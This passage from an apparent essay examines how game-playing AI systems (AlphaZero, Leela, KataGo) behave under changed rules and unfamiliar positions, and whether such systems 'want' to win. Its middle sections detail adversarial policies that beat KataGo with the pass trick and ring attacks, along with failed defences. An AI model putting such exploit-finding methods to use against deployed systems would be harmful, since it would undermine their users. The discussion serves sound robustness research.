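Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) came close to running this experiment in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*. They trained small AlphaZero-style networks for 20 hours each on variants of nine board games, then tested each network on other variants of the same game. One of the variants was misère Hex, where connecting your two sides of the board loses the game instead of winning it.

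Each transferred network played 300 games against a network trained on the new variant. Both sides searched under the new rules with 800 simulations per move. The table shows how often the network trained on ordinary 11×11 Hex won.

| Game | Without further training | After 20 more hours of training on that game |
|---|---|---|
| Hex, 7×7 | 20.33% | 48.33% |
| Hex, 9×9 | 30.33% | 71.00% |
| Hex, 13×13 | 100% | 100% |
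| Hex, 19×19 | 100% | 100% |
| Misère Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 98.33% |

On larger boards, the network beat networks trained on those boards, but it lost every game when the aim was reversed. The network trained on misère Hex also lost every game of ordinary Hex. As in the thought experiment, the networks lost even though the search could score any finished game correctly.

These results are consistent with the network pursuing an outdated aim, but they don't prove that it was. The opponents had trained on the game, so a score of 0% shows only that the transferred network was much weaker than they were. A network trained on a 13×13 board also lost every game of ordinary Hex on the 11×11 board, even though the aim was the same. Misère games also soon lead to positions that players of ordinary Hex would avoid.

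To help separate the causes, a program could combine two of the existing networks, taking its priors from the one trained on ordinary Hex and its values from the one trained on misère Hex. If it played misère Hex well, the old values were the main problem. If it still lost, the old priors were enough to ruin its play.

Extra training probably helped the transferred network recover to 98.33%, since it had by then trained for 40 hours in total and its opponent for only 20. Some of the old knowledge probably helped as well, because a player has to recognise a developing connection whether the aim is to complete it or avoid it. But a network that had started on 19×19 Hex won only 3.33% of its misère games after the same retraining.

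Earlier learning can do lasting harm. In Diagonal Hex, only diagonal connections count. A network trained on the 13×13 version and then retrained for 20 hours on ordinary 13×13 Hex lost every game to a network trained only on ordinary Hex. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the value network may be partly responsible, because ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in ordinary Hex. The two games may also differ too much in what counts as a connection.

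### Horde chess

Reversing the aim makes the old behaviour as harmful as possible, but a milder change can leave much of it useful. In the chess variant Horde, for example, White has 36 pawns and no king. White still tries to checkmate Black, while Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tried Horde on a network of 270 million parameters. It had learned to copy Stockfish's best move in positions from standard chess, and it played without search. Its opponents were five weakened settings of Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish that can play chess variants. The network came last, winning 31 of its 250 games as White and 45 of its 250 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its table of results shows that 76 is the total for both colours.)

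Mészáros and colleagues point out that the network did better as Black, with a new aim, than as White, with the usual one. It played Black as though capturing pieces was good. But capturing is usually good in standard chess too, so a response learned there could have suited the new aim. Black also seems to be the easier side, since it won 61% of the games that the five engines played against each other.

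The results for White are more informative, because White's aim hadn't changed. The network still won only about one game in eight, so an army of 36 pawns was enough to make it play badly. The pawns could also explain its poor results as Black, so Horde is a weak test of whether the network can adopt a new goal.

### Shuffled starting positions

Chess960 keeps the aim of standard chess and nearly all its rules, but shuffles the pieces behind the pawns into one of 960 arrangements. Memorised openings are of little use, so the player has to rely on more general skills. If a program trained on standard chess plays Chess960 badly, it can't be because it's pursuing an old aim.

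Ruoss and colleagues tested a network with 9 million parameters on Chess960. Against bots on Lichess, it rated 2,054 in standard chess and 1,539 in Chess960. Lichess rates the two games separately, so the 515-point gap is only a rough guide to how much strength the network lost. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) write in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-parameter network falls from a rating of 2,750 in standard chess to near amateur level in Chess960. They credit this to Ruoss and colleagues and report no games of their own, but Ruoss and colleagues tested the smaller network on Chess960, not this one.

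Lomasov and colleagues studied the large network's activations instead. They trained probes to detect six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knights on secure advanced squares, in positions from standard chess. They then tested the probes on 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960 games. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, ranging from 1.5 to 11.7 depending on the concept and the type of probe.

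The researchers conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts. Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because a probe can fail on new positions even if the network still represents the concept there in a slightly different way. The probes also didn't test whether the network uses these concepts to choose its moves. The size of the fall in probe accuracy suggests that much of what the network had learned carried over to the shuffled positions.

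Mészáros and colleagues measured playing strength directly, again with their own network. On Lichess, its rating was 1,550 in standard chess and 1,571 in Chess960, a difference well within the margin of error. But in a tournament against Stockfish at five weakened settings, it came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960.

They suggest that the results differ because of the opponents. People rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so shuffling the pieces weakens them too. Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in both games. This would also help explain the large drop that Ruoss and colleagues found, since their network played bots. If so, the network depends on familiar positions about as much as human players do, and more than a program that searches.

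Both networks learned from Stockfish and play without search. An AlphaZero-type program might lose less strength, because its search could correct some of the network's errors in unfamiliar positions.

### New rules with an old network

The best-known work on AlphaZero and altered chess rules is *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020). It trained the program from scratch for each set of rules, including chess without castling, to find out what good play looks like under them. This tests how general the training method is, but can't show how well a network trained on standard chess would adapt to altered rules.

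In *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, Tan and Motani (2022) trained AlphaZero on a noughts-and-crosses board with a brick blocking one square, then moved the brick and kept the old network. AlphaZero adapted less well than two methods that search without a trained network. More search wasn't enough for some brick positions, but training on more varied brick positions helped. The game is small enough for a plain search to work out most of the consequences, so an outdated network hinders more than it helps. Plain search would not have this advantage in chess.

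In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) tested whether the problem was the old priors or the old values. They used a maze on an 8×8 grid, where the agent starts in one corner and earns a reward for reaching the opposite one. Two walls cross the maze, each with a gap at one end. The researchers trained AlphaZero with the gaps at opposite ends and then moved one or both gaps.

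The search used the correct new map, but the network's only input was the agent's position, so its output for each square stayed the same. Removing the priors from the search helped in some of the mazes where only one gap had moved. When both gaps had moved, so that the old route was completely wrong, standard AlphaZero failed even with a larger search, and removing the priors didn't solve the problem.

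Much of the trouble therefore came from the value network, even though the aim had not changed. The network had learned how soon the agent used to reach the goal from each square, and some of those squares were now behind a closed gap. A value estimate can go out of date when either the aim or the way to achieve it changes, so bad values alone don't show that a system is pursuing an old goal.

The search was slow to correct these values because walking into a wall left the agent where it was. Each step reduces the value of a future reward by 5%, so it takes 14 bumps in a row before the estimate at the end of a simulated path counts for less than half. Tamassia and Böhmer stopped the search from following paths that returned to an earlier square. They also removed the exploration bonus and reused the results of earlier searches. With all three changes, the program found nearly optimal routes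 using the old network and little search. Without the ban on loops, it almost always failed, however much it searched.

This program's ability to adapt to the new maze depended on a detail of the hand-written search. The fix suits a maze, where going round in circles is never useful. In chess and Go, a search can waste effort in many ways without repeating a position, and an opponent can exploit the mistake.

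### Changing komi

Programmers can change the aim more cleanly in Go by changing komi, the extra points White gets to make up for moving second. Suppose a network has trained only with a komi of 7.5, and the programmers then raise it to 20.5 without retraining. If Black finishes ten points ahead on the board, Black now loses by 10.5 points instead of winning by 2.5.

In the middle of the game, the old value network would still rate such a position as good for Black. The search would choose safe moves to protect a lead that Black no longer has, when Black should be taking risks. Once its lines began to reach the end of the game, the search would show that Black was losing, perhaps too late for Black to recover.

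Komi doesn't affect the capture rules or the starting position, so most of the network's move suggestions would remain sensible, at least early on. Excessive caution by Black would therefore point mainly to the outdated aim. KataGo would be less suitable for this test because it trained with varying komi and its network receives the current komi as an input. To test it, experimenters would have to use a komi far outside its training range.

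### Playing without a piece

In an odds game, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. The aim is still to win and the pieces move as usual, but the positions are unfamiliar and the opponent is weaker. The weaker opponent matters because AlphaZero's value network forecasts games between copies of the same program. If Leela starts without its queen, a copy of Leela would beat it after almost any move, so almost all its moves get similarly bad values. A human opponent may make mistakes after some of these moves but not others.

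Leela's developers partly deal with this through a setting called Contempt, which adjusts the predicted chances of a win, draw or loss to allow for a weaker opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that standard networks with this setting played noticeably worse as the missing pieces increased in number or value. Missing bishops were a particular problem. The network "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence" and did not account for the pawn weaknesses their absence caused.

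The Contempt setting can't supply this kind of knowledge about positions. The mistake with the bishops seems to come from a judgement that works in normal openings, where both bishops are on the board, and persists when they aren't. This is the developers' impression from watching games, not a controlled test, but the mistake is more consistent with an unfamiliar position than with an outdated aim.

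The developers then trained a network further on games in which it started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes the opponent as an engine that imitates strong human play, and reports a substantial gain in strength. The extra training changed both the positions and the opponent, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gain. Training another network at the same odds against a copy of itself would help separate the two effects.

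Some of this learning carries over to other handicaps. In Leela Chess Zero's *leela odds challenges on lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026), Leela gave up its queen in exchange for one of the opponent's knights. It had no network trained for these odds, so it used one trained for games without a rook. It scored over 86% in about 300 fast games against strong players, including several international masters. The standard network has no score under the same conditions, so it's unclear how much the special training helped. With both Contempt and the extra training, people supplied the information about the opponent before the game began.

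## What happens in positions that self-play rarely reaches?

Strong programs can also fail under the usual rules, aim and starting position when an opponent steers the game towards positions that rarely come up in self-play. Researchers have found such failures in Go by training a program purely to beat KataGo, and in small mathematical games by comparing a program's moves with those of a perfect solver.

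### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker by playing it against fixed copies of KataGo instead of against itself. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. The attacker's search used KataGo's policy network to choose the opponent's replies, so it favoured moves that KataGo would answer badly, even if a good player would refute them. The attacker started from random play against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones once it was winning often enough.

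The first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It secured one corner and left stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too and won. Tromp-Taylor scoring counts the board as it stands, so the stray stones cost KataGo the points for that area. Human players would normally agree that the stones were dead and remove them. The attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

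They trained a second attacker against the corrected KataGo, and it found a completely different method. In Go, stones never move once they are on the board. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. The attack goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker builds a small group that can't survive on its own.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's stones join up into a ring.
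3. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but plays elsewhere. The attacker occupies the last empty point next to the ring and captures all of it.

The ring is so large that losing it decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

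| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits (simulations) per move. Running 10 million visits takes more than an hour per move, even on high-end home computers. The attacker used only 600 visits per move and played no better with more.

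The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Elo ratings can't describe this circle because they place every player on a single scale. KataGo's very high rating therefore doesn't guarantee that it will beat an opponent unlike those it has played.

One member of the team, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the method against several other strong Go programs. The weakness is therefore a general misjudgement that a person can understand and exploit, and it doesn't depend on one exact sequence of moves.

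### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022 on, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games in positions where a player was carrying out the ring attack. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even with KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network using 4,096 visits.

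Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's own continued and expanded training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained partly against the latest attacker, and a new attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The third was a different kind of network.

All three held up well against attacks they had already faced, but newly trained attackers beat them, again using rings. The table shows how often the new attackers won against the first two.

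| Defended program | KataGo with 4,096 visits | KataGo with 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | 59% | 42% |

Between the first two rows, KataGo's developers added the December attacker's positions to the training data. That attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. A new attacker with a bigger, more oblong ring then won 56% of its games at 65,536 visits. Its training took 9% as much computation as KataGo's, including the training of the earlier attackers it was built on.

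The rings differ mainly in their size, their location and the shape of the group inside. These differences hardly matter to a human player, because the same answer works every time. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what KataGo learned about one kind of ring didn't carry over smoothly to the next. The program that came out of the arms race had also become worse at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the original KataGo. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited how many rounds the team could run.

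In one attack on the December 2023 network, which didn't use a ring, KataGo gave away two stones where a player would normally capture one back. But the recapture would have repeated an earlier position, which the rules forbid. KataGo's network had trained with this rule, and its input even marks the moves it forbids. The attacker won 91% of its games this way when KataGo used 512 visits.

The third defence tested whether the weakness comes from KataGo's convolutional network, which mostly combines information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network may learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. A transformer isn't limited in this way, so Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play until it matched top human players when using 32,768 visits. Even with 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of its games against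 a ring attacker. So the convolutional design isn't the main cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better.

The remaining possible cause is self-play. To build a ring, the attacker has to make moves that are bad against a sensible opponent, so two strong copies of the same program will rarely produce one. If a ring does appear and the network rates it as safe, neither copy will try to capture it. The ring's owner then wins, which seems to confirm the rating. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly by training a similar program without self-play and attacking it. Tseng and colleagues' tests also stop at the networks of May 2024 and don't cover the larger ones that KataGo's developers began releasing that month.

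### Nim, a game with a known answer

Nobody knows the perfect move in most Go positions, so an error may stay hidden until an opponent exploits it. In Nim, anyone can work out the perfect move with pencil and paper. Players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find the winning move, write the size of each heap in binary and add up the columns without carrying. A column's sum is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if it contains an even number. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, this gives:

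| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sum, 1001, is 9 in ordinary notation. Whenever the sum isn't zero, the player to move can win by making it zero. Here, removing the whole heap of nine leaves 1, 3, 5 and 7, whose sum is zero. Any reply changes one heap, so it makes at least one column nonzero, and the first player can always make the sum zero again. The empty board has a sum of zero, so the player who keeps making the sum zero eventually takes the last counter.

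The rule depends on parity, whether a number is odd or even, which is notoriously hard for neural networks to learn. A network usually improves by picking up partial clues and refining them, and parity offers no partial clues. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, illustrate this by noting that a chessboard with one corner covered still gives a fair idea of who is winning, while a Nim position with any part covered gives no idea at all.

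Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, using 50 to 100 simulations per move. They then compared the networks with the exact rule.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network right about who is winning | Policy network's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90% | Much better than random |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% | Smaller advantage over random |
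| 7 | 645,120 | About 50%, no better than guessing | Almost the same as random |

During the same training, the programs got better at beating their own earlier versions, although the seven-heap program stopped improving after about 420 rounds. An Elo rating based on those games would therefore rise even where the network had learned almost nothing about the rule.

Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) announced the study's publication in the journal *Machine Learning* in March 2026 and quoted Riis's conclusion that impressive performance doesn't prove a system has learned the underlying principle.

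### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, often by steering the game into familiar positions. An expert finds the best move in every position that legal play can produce.

A clear example is a Nim board with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. A champion has to remember only one move, which is to take both counters from the heap of two. After that, every heap holds one counter, and the players' choices no longer affect the result. An expert also has to handle positions where some of the single counters are gone but the heap of two remains, by taking two counters from that heap if an even number of single counters is left and one if the number is odd. Self-play from the starting position does little to teach a program this rule.

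The five-heap program shows the same difference. In the starting position, its policy network gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the heap of nine, but the network gave 97.4% to taking eight. The value network correctly rated taking eight as losing. Even so, after about 4.2 million simulations, the winning move had received only 0.00021% of the visits, or about nine. The game has only 3,840 positions, so a program that checked them all would have solved it with about a thousandth of the work.

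Search did correct a similar mistake on six heaps, where the policy network gave the losing move it rated highest a prior of only 47.4%. The winning move's share of visits rose from 0.29% after 1,024 simulations to 53.7% after 65,536 and 99.1% after 4.2 million. An overconfident prior can therefore harm search more than an uncertain one, as the way search uses priors to allocate visits also suggests.

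The seven-heap program, which isn't a champion, gave the opening moves nearly equal priors, and its value network rated them all as about even. Three of them win: taking three from the heap of nine, seven from the heap of eleven, or eleven from the heap of thirteen. After 4.2 million simulations, the second had 1.15% of the visits and the third 0.65%. The first move's share is unknown because the paper lists it, apparently by mistake, as taking seven from the heap of nine.

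### Rarely seen or hard to learn?

A program may misplay a position because it rarely saw anything similar in training, or because its network has trouble learning the rule that the position requires. Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments on five heaps to separate these explanations.

One experiment replaced the networks with tables that store a separate entry for every position. A table can't generalise, but it can hold any rule exactly, including one based on parity. The tables were about 80% accurate. They were about twice as accurate as the policy network at choosing moves, but there was little difference in judging who was winning. The training was otherwise the same, so the policy network's extra errors probably come from the difficulty of the rule. The tables' errors can't come from this difficulty, so they must come from positions rarely or never visited, or from wrong answers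 in the training data.

In the other experiment, each player could take counters only from certain heaps, and lost if there were none left for them to take. The best strategy is to take one counter at a time, and the network learned this within ten rounds of training. Zhou and Riis see this as evidence that parity was the obstacle in ordinary Nim. However, "always take one" is a very simple strategy, so the network might also have struggled with a complicated rule that has nothing to do with parity. Zhou and Riis also tried only one type of network, which reads the heaps in order although the order makes no difference, and they don't claim that no AlphaZero-style program could master Nim.

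The difficulty also depends on the network's input. *NIM*, an online demonstration from Queen Mary University of London, describes a network that stays close to chance when it receives only the current heaps. A network that also receives the previous position can learn a simpler rule. If the sum was zero before the opponent's move, the player only has to cancel the change the opponent made. This shortcut doesn't work when the earlier sum wasn't zero, so it's more useful to a champion than to an expert.

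*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* tested the same idea in Chomp, the game with the poisoned chocolate bar, and it didn't help. On a 9×10 bar, a program that saw the last three positions chose a winning move in 48.3% of the positions that had one, compared with 60.9% for the plain program. Recent positions offer no similar shortcut in Chomp because a bite removes a whole block of squares.

A second change to training worked much better. The researchers had a perfect solver mark the best moves in positions from self-play, and trained the policy network on those moves as well as on the search's visit counts. They didn't change the search. They tested the programs in 60 complete games and in a small set of randomly generated positions.

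| Game | Best moves, plain program | Best moves, with solver's help | Games without a mistake, with solver's help | Random positions right, with solver's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |

The plain program made at least one mistake every time it played any of the three games. The solver's help closed most of the gap in Chomp but much less of it in Connect Four. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* describes the Connect Four play as near-perfect in its ICML 2026 abstract, which is hard to reconcile with no perfect games out of 60.

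In Chomp, then, the network could represent nearly perfect play, but ordinary self-play hadn't taught it to play that way. The 10×11 program was also a champion but not an expert, since it played perfectly from the starting position but made mistakes in six of 35 random positions. The researchers suggest that perfect play may never lead to such positions, so the program had little practice in them. That fits the 9×10 results, where the program made more mistakes in its games but none in the random positions, although these samples are very small.

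A network can also learn the wrong answer from self-play. In Connect Four, the plain program's games included 814 positions in which the player to move would have lost against perfect play. That player won from 117 of them, or 14.4%, because the opponent made a mistake. Training would record all 117 as wins. Wrong results like these are especially harmful in Nim, where even a modest share of them can stop a network from learning parity at all.

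All these programs had far less training than AlphaZero. The Chomp programs played 7,000 games each and the Connect Four programs 14,000, while AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess. More training might remove many of their errors. KataGo has had far more training than any of them, so its failures are better evidence that some errors remain even in a very strong program.

Both explanations seem to apply to KataGo. It learned to defend against a particular kind of ring after training on it, so lack of experience was part of the problem. But it then failed against slightly different rings, which suggests that it hadn't learned the simple principle that human players use. The training may have rewarded a narrower rule that fitted the examples just as well, so the failure needn't mean that the principle is hard for a network to represent, as parity is.

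### Which errors does more search correct?

Misplaying an unfamiliar position doesn't prove that a program isn't trying to win, since people misplay such positions too, and so would a perfectly rational player with limited time. If the program erred only because it calculated too little, more search should correct the error about as quickly as it corrects ordinary mistakes.

Tseng and colleagues compared how fast each defended program's results improved with more search against an attacker and against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. Several attacks on the arms-race program quickly became less effective as it searched more. One attacker, which leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture, won 81% of its games when the program used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another, which starts by passing several times, fell from 91% to 5%. The program's errors against these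 attackers look like the result of limited calculation.

The defended programs needed more extra search to beat the strongest ring attackers than to beat copies of themselves. The original KataGo also gained surprisingly little from extra search. By the Elo formula, it trails an attacker that loses to amateurs by about 620 points at 4,096 visits, and still trails by about 160 at 10 million visits, which is about 2,400 times as much search.

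Zhou and Riis found both kinds of error in Leela. They built a chess position in which one side of the board works like a small game of Nim and whoever has to move on the other side loses. Parity also matters in real endgames, where a player may be safe unless they have to move. In the constructed position, Leela's policy network gave a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one, but the search found the winning move after examining only three positions.

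In another position, from a game against Stockfish, White could force checkmate in five moves, but Leela missed it after searching more than a million positions. The first move of the mate had a prior of 16.5%, the second highest, so the search must have tried it early. The search probably failed later in the line, because of a low prior for a later move or bad value estimates. Zhou and Riis say that a conventional engine would find this mate almost instantly.

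So in some of these cases the program had plenty of time but spent it examining the wrong moves, because the same faulty network guided the search. Unlimited search should eventually correct the errors in Nim and chess, but the largest searches anyone tried didn't correct them.

Tseng and colleagues propose a way to compare programs with people that doesn't depend on search budgets. Suppose a program is losing, and an observer who knows where it goes wrong lets an ordinary human player take over for a few moves. If the human can reliably rescue the game without being told what happens next, the program has failed in a way that a person would not. Every Go program they tested failed by this standard. Against a ring attack, for example, an amateur only has to capture the small group inside. The program's failure to do so is hard to explain as a lack of time, because the amateur calculates far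 less than KataGo.

KataGo rated its chance of winning at over 99%, which also suggests that it misjudged the position. A player who knows they are short of time should be unsure about a complicated position.

People have persistent blind spots too. Someone who has never learned the rule for Nim won't find the right move on a large board just by thinking for longer. So a persistent error doesn't show that a player has no goal. KataGo may choose moves for their expected results but badly misjudge those results, just as a person pursuing a goal can act on a false belief.

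A person who loses a ring would probably watch for the trick in the next game, but KataGo's weights stay fixed between games, so it doesn't learn from the loss. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a program while its opponents are still learning to exploit it, but they didn't test this defence.

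## Does "it wants to win" predict what the system does?

Someone who watches KataGo lose a ring of stones can still say that it wanted to win and misjudged the position. This description leaves out search trees and network layers. On one well-known view, that doesn't matter, because a system has a goal if describing it as having one is a good way to predict what it does.

### Dennett's chess computer

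The philosopher Daniel Dennett set out this view in 1971, using the example of a person playing chess against a computer. The person predicts the computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the position, then asking what move would make sense. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. The person could also try tracing the electricity through the computer's circuits (the physical stance) or working through its program (the design stance), but nobody could do either during a game against a good program. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires only in relation to someone's attempt to explain and predict it.

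Dennett repeated a programmer's complaint about a rival chess program: "it thinks it should get its queen out early." An opponent who knows this can plan to chase the queen around the board. But nothing in the program amounts to a rule about bringing the queen out. The tendency comes from parts of the program working together.

The complaint about the queen helps predict moves that "it wants to win" doesn't. Bringing the queen out early is usually bad play, so an observer who assumed only a wish to win and good judgement would predict a different move. Similarly, nobody wrote T82's preference for safe moves into the network, and it predicts errors that the aim of winning doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues could also weaken that preference, but only by changing the network's activations, and being able to predict the preference from outside doesn't show how to do that.

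### Predicting the result without the moves

Attributing a goal to a player can sometimes help us predict the result of a game even when it can't help us predict a single move. In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player guessing the next move can only pick the best move they can find, so they would make the same guess for either player. Their belief that Kasparov is stronger affects only their prediction of the result. Yudkowsky compares this to getting a lift to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict the turns but can predict that they will reach the airport, and would be just as confident starting from a different house.

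A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objected that the same is true of coins. Nobody can predict one toss, but about half of a long series will be heads, and a coin isn't trying to do anything. A comment on *Belief in Intelligence* answers a similar objection about pinball machines. The probability of each bounce is enough to prove that the ball will reach the bottom, but probabilities for Kasparov's moves aren't enough to predict the winner without also knowing that he is trying to win.

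This is true of an onlooker's probabilities, since Kasparov would have no advantage in a game the weak player simulated from their own guesses. But it isn't true of the probabilities with which a player actually chooses moves. Leela's policy network gives those probabilities for every position, so anyone can use them to play a thousand games against an opponent and count the wins, without mentioning goals.

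Elo ratings can be used to forecast results without assuming anything about goals, and knowing that a system wants to win isn't enough to predict that it will. AlphaZero and Stockfish both play as if they want to win, but most of their games against each other were draws. A goal is more useful for predicting behavior in situations with no past results, such as the route someone will drive from a different house.

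### Do chess programs want to win?

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that they couldn't predict Stockfish's moves but could easily predict that it would beat them. The book's reason for describing Stockfish as wanting to win, quoted in Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), is that it defends its pieces, lays traps and exploits weaknesses. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training tends to produce such behaviour because it works. Any successful chess engine will protect its queen, for example. They conclude that a mind trained to succeed "is being trained to want".

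*Resources for Chapter 3*, also in the supplement, defines wanting as reliably steering towards certain outcomes, while anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes. Saying that the program wants to win therefore doesn't mean that it has feelings. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares borrows an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples.

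*The Road to Wanting* explains why training might favour this kind of flexibility. A driver who has learned the street map can plan a route to a new destination, which a memorised list of turns doesn't allow. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a digger wasp that drags its prey to its burrow, then checks inside for problems before taking the prey in. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the prey a few inches away during each check, the wasp repeated the whole routine 40 times. In another colony, a wasp skipped the check after two or three repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares expect planning to develop gradually, because even a little of it helps.

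On this definition, "it wants to win" can be false. AlphaZero fits the definition well in ordinary games, where it can overcome almost any defence. KataGo fits it badly under the ring attack, because it makes much the same mistake in game after game. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* that Stockfish steers the game towards checkmate no matter what clever moves a human finds. People could have said the same of KataGo's play until someone found moves that beat it. Stockfish works differently, so KataGo's weakness doesn't show that Stockfish has a similar one.

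Saying that a system wants to win also suggests behaviour that never happens. A person desperate to win might distract the opponent or hide the power cable, but Stockfish only outputs chess moves. The forecaster has to know this from Stockfish's design, so even here the intentional stance depends on some knowledge of how the system works.

Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a reply to the book, objects that treating computers as agents "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". It argues that a computer just follows simple instructions, and that its goal-oriented behaviour is a property of its training, not evidence of independent agency. One commenter asked whether human brains do anything other than computation. If brains only compute, following instructions doesn't rule out having desires. The objection is still useful for forecasting, because if training produced the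 behaviour, it may not continue under different conditions.

### Does every behaviour maximise something?

Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It sets a few conditions on an agent's preferences, one of which is that an agent that prefers A to B, and B to C, must also prefer A to C. If it preferred C to A instead, it might pay a penny to exchange C for B, another to exchange B for A, and a third to exchange A for C, ending up with what it had at the start but three pennies poorer. If the preferences meet all the conditions, some utility function U gives every outcome a number, and the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected U. AI safety researchers call arguments of this kind coherence arguments.

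Rohin Shah, who later led the *Goal Misgeneralization* experiments, argued that this doesn't show that a system has goals in the ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* gives Shah's argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Any behaviour maximises some utility function.
2. Not all behaviour is goal-directed.
3. So behaviour that maximises a utility function need not be goal-directed.

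Suppose a noughts-and-crosses program always takes the free square with the lowest number, even if that loses the game. Let U be 1 for games in which it always does this and 0 for all others. The program maximises U perfectly. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that a suitable U exists for any history of behaviour. But a U fitted this way doesn't help anyone predict the program, because writing it down requires describing what the program does.

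The commenter who sets out Shah's premises accepts the argument as technically sound, but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that there is still pressure towards goals, even without a logical guarantee. A system with circular preferences keeps losing by its own standards, so it has a reason to change. This is a good argument that preferences will become more consistent, but the noughts-and-crosses program is already perfectly consistent and still isn't trying to win.

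For chess programs, a better reply is that training works against any preference that often loses games, such as one for low-numbered squares. But this argument relies on how people train the program, not on the theorem.

The claim "it maximises U" therefore predicts little unless U is restricted, for example to simple functions or to functions that depend only on results such as wins and losses. Researchers have used both restrictions to measure goal-directedness.

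### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A device description lists which output follows each input, while an agent description gives the function that the system optimises. Bayes' rule then says how far the observed behaviour should change the odds:

new odds of agent to device = old odds × p(behaviour | agent) / p(behaviour | device)

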